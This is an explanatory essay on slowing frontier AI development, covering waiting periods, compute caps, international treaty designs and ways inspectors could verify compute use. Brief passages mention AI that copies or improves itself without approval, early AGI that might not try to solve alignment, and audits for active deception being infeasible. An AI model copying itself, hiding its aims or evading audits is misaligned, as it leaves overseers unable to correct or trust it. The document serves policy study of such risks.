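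Slower growth would have a more lasting effect. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that doubled every four months would then double every eight. But the model leaves out the possibility of AI driving an explosion by improving software alone, which is one of the main things pacing is meant to prevent.

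### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has used its own forecasting model to estimate the effect of waiting periods. Eli Lifland gives the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026):

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
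| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes the rule stays in force throughout the takeoff. Anthropic has promised less, since its experiment covers only models that advance the frontier. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI may reach either milestone first, which would shorten the delay for the world.

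The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days gain 84 days. He deliberately assumes that no progress happens during the waits, so his figure is close to an upper limit. In reality, researchers keep working with the previous model. If that model makes them twice as fast as they would be without AI, and its successor would make them three times as fast, they do 28 days' worth of unaided work in each 14-day wait instead of 42. With the new model, they can make up the missing 14 days' worth in under five days, so each wait delays them by only about five days.

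The six-week delay in pretraining gains even less time by this measure. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continued during the delay, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay may make Anthropic lose its place in the race without slowing the field much. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used the time to make the model harder to steal.

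Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

Häggström considers the voluntary steps almost worthless. He first compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour while driving in fog near the Grand Canyon, then changed the 50 to 85 after the second essay. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not others do. This argument is strong if the company's own work is the main danger, but weaker if rivals would soon do the same work, as in Gan's model, where restraint by one laboratory achieves about a quarter of what a common rule does.

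### Companies as their own police

Amodei's evaluators have a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed manifestos by technology executives, replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective because the law puts them there and backs them with heavy fines. He expects voluntary evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on Enron.

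He worries partly about pay, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn much less may hope to be hired by the company they are judging, while those who earn as much may depend on the company's investors. He also quotes a critic who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

This is a good objection to the voluntary version, but it is weaker against Amodei's November proposal, which would make access compulsory and let the government block a model. Evaluators can also be useful without formal power. For example, the investigators who spent six days at OpenAI published an unflattering account of its agents. But OpenAI had let them in, and a company with more to hide might not. If the government certified and paid the evaluators, they would depend less on the companies.

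### Whether the leading companies would gain

Karpf also notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, and argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit it. Rules requiring tests and audits that Anthropic already runs would cost its competitors more than Anthropic. Amodei answers that recent state laws spare small firms, since California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply some or all of their rules only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, startups say these exemptions don't free them from the burden.

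The objection applies to some mechanisms more than others. Audits and safety cases have fixed costs, which a large company can bear more easily. A waiting period or a cap is more likely to hurt the leader, because it has the best model to hold back and its competitors can use the time to catch up. Caps also leave less room for favoritism. A government hostile to a company could reject its safety case, but would find it harder to manipulate a percentage that applies to every company.

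### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, even if their motives are good. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman is right that companies can do much without an exemption, since any company may decide on its own to slow down, admit evaluators or publish its use of computing power.

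The law is a greater obstacle to the agreements that matter most in a race, those in which each company slows down because the others promise to. Congress could remove that obstacle by imposing the same limit on everyone. Verified disclosures might also help without a formal agreement, because each company could see that its rivals had slowed and decide to do the same. Lawyers might still ask whether sharing that information amounted to an agreement. Under the White House Accord, the companies meet to set safety standards, but the president's approval does not change the law.

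### A rival abroad

American rules do not bind Chinese companies, but the AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the answers of American models and could steal American methods. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. If American companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the American lead might grow. The US government could also lift the limits if it noticed in time that China was getting close.

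Amodei likewise thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and wants to protect it with export controls on chips. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international limits, though fairly pessimistic about both. He sees some leverage because frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain.

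The proposed waiting periods would fit within the American lead, though a year-long delay might use up most of it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

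## International limits and how they could be checked

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a leading country could slow down alone before a rival caught up, and what two rivals would need in order to slow down together.

### How long one country can hold back

Gan adds a foreign country to his earlier model of competing laboratories. The country starts six months behind and develops AI at full speed. If the leader stops, the country needs about 12 months to catch up, because it initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader but has less to copy as the gap closes. It then has to rely on its own slower research.

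In the earlier model, a common rule for the laboratories cut the risk of catastrophe to 6 per cent. With a foreign rival, a leading country that follows this rule loses its lead after about 13.6 months. If it instead puts a constant share of its computing power into capability research, it needs a share of at least 0.85 per cent to keep its lead. At that minimum, the risk of a global catastrophe is 72 per cent, not much lower than the 80 per cent when both countries race. Most of the 72 per cent comes from the rival, which has more time to build dangerous systems of its own. The best constant share for keeping the lead is 2.5 per cent, which carries a 57 per cent risk.

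A 12-month pause lowers the risk to 29 per cent if the freed computing power goes to safety research and the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, for instance by stopping its project. If the second country also completes its project, the risk is 94 per cent.

Some domestic rules increase the global risk in this model. The waiting period that Gan tested raises it from 80 to 87 per cent, and a monthly ceiling on risk raises it to 97 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up at that point.

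### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither loses ground to the other, but each has a reason to cheat. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 per cent, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger.

In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 points if its rival does not respond in time, but only 1 point if the rival finds out and resumes racing. If the probability of discovery in time is p, cheating earns 3.2 − 2.2p points on average. Complying is at least as good once p reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent, so inspectors don't have to be certain of catching a cheat.

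They do have to be quick, and the time they have shrinks as the pause goes on. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a country that starts cheating after two years has 16 times as much as it had at the start. It can then reach the leader's frozen level in less than half the time, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. To keep the chance of discovery at 32 per cent, both countries have to pay for more monitoring:

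| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, in points per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 points from the agreement, so after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if it cost twice as much. If both sides also promised to do the same safety research, and this was checked along with the pause, the agreement would last 25.5 months. Slower growth in computing power should also extend the agreement, since it lasts only 10.9 months instead of 18.9 when computing power doubles every three months rather than every six.

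Near-equal rivals have less time. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. At the basic cost of monitoring, no agreement between them would hold. This is a reason to negotiate while the United States still has far more chips than China, though China may be reluctant to freeze a gap it hopes to close.

Gan chose the points and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. In the model, a follower that cheats gets ahead only temporarily, because the leader eventually restarts and still finishes first. Cheating is worthwhile only if a country can use a temporary lead. The threat to restart may also not be believable, because a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to stay paused if a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the model includes that risk, the agreement holds only from month 6.1, when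 safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4.

### What an agreement could forbid

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would halt work toward superintelligence until researchers could make it safe, which might take decades. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so a new run of that size would be illegal. People could still use existing models and develop specialized AI, such as software for self-driving cars.

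Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and four years to perform 10^24. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council and press other countries to join. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions and, as a last resort, would disrupt the offending project, much as in deterrence by sabotage.

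The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a slower path to superintelligence instead of a halt. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries declare their chips and stop all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires companies to publish their algorithms and let outsiders use their models. The companies keep the models' weights private because a secret project could use them to start an intelligence explosion.

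Under the plan, each side would also build data centers where its rival could seize them, China in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to keep them from the other. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, concedes that if the data centers survived a collapse, the race that followed would be faster than if they had never been built.

The two proposals differ mainly on how long a treaty can last. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade, and would rather reach superintelligence under a working agreement than in a race after one collapses. It also expects more capable AI to help with alignment. MIRI's proposal calls relying on such help an irresponsible gamble, because early AGI might be unable to solve alignment or might not be trying to.

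A joint international project would put the most advanced AI development in one institution and forbid it elsewhere. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a project, the Multinational AGI Consortium, in 2023. With no rival, its scientists could take as long as they needed, but they would still have to solve the control problem, and governments would have to agree on who commanded the AI it built. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946. Its Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and the United States would have given up its bombs once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A joint AI project would face the same question of whether the leading country must give up its advantage before or after inspections begin.

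States could also start with a narrow pact on warning signs. In Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines", including one against AI that copies or improves itself without explicit human approval. A pact might require each government to tell the other about such an event and suspend the work. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might cause a war. The channel that Trump and Xi set up in 2026 could carry such warnings, though neither government has promised to send any.

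| Design | What it forbids | Who joins | How cheating comes to light | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt treaty | Large training runs and research leading toward superintelligence | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, spying | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Plan A | All new training at first, later secret research | The United States and China, then other countries with major AI programs or chip industries | Declared chips, audits, published research | Loss of the data centers if the agreement collapses |
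| Joint project | Advanced AI development outside the project | The project's members, who must also stop outsiders | Chip tracking and inspections outside the project | Whatever penalties the members agree on |
| Narrow pact | Crossing an agreed danger line | Two governments are enough to begin | Tests and incident reports | Notification and a temporary stop |

MIRI admits in its proposal that the political will for a halt does not exist, and suggests building up to one in stages. The AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from leading AI companies. The public may be more willing. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

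### How inspectors could check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI needs a lot of it. Few factories can make the necessary chips, and most of the chips are in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about Plan A, write that roughly 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare.

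*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to see that none leave. They wouldn't have to check every chip, because if 1 per cent of the declared chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspection as relatively established, and asking owners at short notice to return particular chips as novel. Engineers could also design chips that prove their location, but these would have to resist tampering and would not account for the chips already in use.

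Counting chips does not reveal what a data center is doing with them. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas small groups of chips can serve customers while exchanging little data with other groups. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups, which would make large training runs impractical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic of a group of chips in a form that both countries can trust. The design is schematic, and the device would supply only raw evidence, so someone would still have to determine whether the recorded activity was legal.

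Cheaters could also disguise forbidden work as permitted work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses software that classifies what chips are doing, and warns that users might fool it much as they trick chatbots into breaking their rules. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so a ban on using AI for certain research would be convincing only if inspectors monitored nearly all chips.

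Inspectors could check a particular training run by repeating parts of it. In a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the developer records its code and data and saves copies of the model during training. The chips occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training from the saved copies and see whether the results match. A developer that had trained on hidden data or for extra steps would have trouble producing a consistent record.

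Even honest records can be hard to check because identical calculations on AI chips can give slightly different results. Developers would need special software or an agreed margin of error. Inspectors would also need access to a company's most valuable secrets, which might require a secure site that neither country controls alone. Simpler totals are easier to share, but according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, checking only the number of training operations, or the share of chips used for training, would probably not be enough.

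None of these methods finds an undeclared data center. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a cheat can get around almost any limit by using unmonitored chips, even a limit that doesn't directly restrict computing power, such as a waiting period. To find hidden sites, governments depend on satellites, electricity and purchase records, spies and whistleblowers. MIRI's proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. As AI takes over more of the research, however, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer could report it.

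| What inspectors need to know | Usable now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Where the declared chips are | Visits, cameras and sales records | Chips that securely prove their location |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors on site, or switching the chips off | Trusted traffic recorders and classifiers that are hard to fool |
| Whether a training run obeyed the rules | Interviews and company records | Repeating parts of the run without exposing secrets |
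| Whether a secret project exists | Spying, satellites, purchase records and whistleblowers | Better ways to find small sites |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspections as ready to use, though they are labor-intensive and cannot be continuous. According to work on AI auditing that it cites, the most demanding level of audit, meant to detect active deception, is not yet feasible. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that better tools would let them turn back on. Cheap verification would therefore lower the economic cost of a treaty as well as the cost of checking compliance. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the initial hardware under Plan A would cost less than $10 billion.

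Checking international limits on AI is a political problem as well as a technical one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the available verification mechanisms but deliberately leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to check some agreements but expects severe political difficulty over AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A government might let inspectors count chips in a commercial data center but refuse to let them examine its drones.

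### When better algorithms defeat a limit on computing power

A limit on operations holds back capability only if developers cannot learn to do more with each operation. According to MIRI's proposal, the number of operations needed for a given level of capability has historically fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than the treaty's legal limit of 10^24 in a little over four years.

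In December 2026, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Many rules, including California's SB 53, use 10^26 as the threshold for frontier AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

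The disclosure also makes secret projects look easier. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in less than eight months. They would need roughly 15 megawatts of electricity, a small fraction of what the largest AI data centers use. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls the news bad for most proposed agreements, and for Plan A in particular. That plan involves publishing new algorithms on the assumption that every group of chips large enough to exploit them is monitored.

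That may go too far. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones, which could have used several times as much computing power. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run to learn which methods to use, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A secret project that had to make its own discoveries would therefore need many more chips than for the final run alone. Under Plan A, however, it could read about other people's discoveries.

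A lower threshold would help for a while, but regulators would have to keep lowering it, and eventually it would cover ordinary research and even home computers. MIRI's proposal therefore also bans some research on algorithms. A single discovery can weaken a limit as much as years of normal progress would. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, or about two years' worth. A research ban is much harder to check than a limit on chips, because researchers can develop an idea on a whiteboard and test it on a small computer.

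The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar weakness. It limited the total tonnage of battleships, which are easy to count. It limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and the naval powers began to compete by building more cruisers.

States or companies could instead limit what models can do. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text. Companies would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. More chips and better algorithms both lower loss, so the limit would cover both kinds of progress. Tracking loss would also reveal sudden accelerations. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early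 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

But pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with more reinforcement learning. Companies could also manipulate the loss to make a model look less capable. A model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have infinite loss on any test text containing a Z, however capable it was. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

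Larsen and colleagues still support the idea, preferably with a limit on algorithmic research. Without one, companies would keep making discoveries they could not use. A company that broke the rules, or a spy who stole the discoveries, could then advance very quickly. This resembles the danger in Gan's model, except that the unused advantage is ideas instead of chips.

### Whether authoritarian states would cheat

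Critics of a treaty say that democracies would keep it while authoritarian governments cheated, and there is strong precedent for such cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections, and Western governments learned much of what they knew about the program from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Soviet institute, who defected in 1989. Iraq cheated despite inspections. Inspectors checked the nuclear material it declared under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while it worked secretly on a bomb until the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors later gained wider powers, including the right to take environmental samples, in countries that agreed to them.

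Stronger checks have worked between the same rivals. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. That treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. The START treaties of 1991 and 2010 limited long-range weapons for about three decades. Russia stopped taking part in inspections before the last of these treaties expired in February 2026. For many years, these agreements let each side see what the other was doing, though they did not end the rivalry.

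Countries have also caught cheating without inspectors on site. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country joined. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery became public. An illegal training run leaves no chemical in the atmosphere, so AI inspectors would have to look for the chips and electricity it uses. Industry also had substitutes for the banned chemicals, while governments would have none for what they might hope to get from superintelligence.

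These cases suggest that whether a government is authoritarian matters less than whether its rivals can detect a violation in time to respond. A dictatorship can silence witnesses more easily, which is one reason not to rely on whistleblowers. But in its proposal, MIRI expects China and the United States to suspect each other of hiding chips, and American companies already do much of their most advanced work in secret.

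Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a state less secure. For example, an inspector who learns how a data center works may also learn how to attack it or steal its models. The proposed traffic recorders and secure sites are meant to prove compliance while revealing less.

The AI Futures Project believes that a secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones. This depends on how many chips a state could hide and how much it could do with them, both of which are hard to estimate. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about this and remain substantially uncertain. Frontier models turn out to need fewer operations than outsiders believed, which makes the optimistic estimates harder to defend.

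### Who would control the enforcers

A body that could find every large group of chips and question every AI researcher would have great power. A government could use the same information to watch political opponents or protect favored companies. Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would also decide which other countries could use advanced chips and for what. Countries with no seat on the council might therefore see the treaty as a way for two powers to share control of AI.

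MIRI responds in its proposal that carrying on without a treaty is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Governments already inspect nuclear sites, control exports and restrict the publication of some nuclear research. Narrow legal powers, oversight by several countries and public reporting could limit abuse.

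The comparison with one to ten people is persuasive if superintelligence is close and likely to obey its owners. If it is far off, people would live under the controls for years to prevent a concentration of power that might never have come. A halt of uncertain length also gives officials a reason to keep their powers, since they would help decide whether the danger had passed. MIRI's proposal suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as many years of success in alignment research, but leaves the details open.

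Plan A spreads power more widely than a joint project would. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and other countries could check what it was doing. Dozens of companies could catch up with the frontier by using the published research. But inspectors would have to watch more places as more companies and countries reached the frontier. In a joint project, inspectors could concentrate on one site, but no rival would be able to resist whoever gained control of it.
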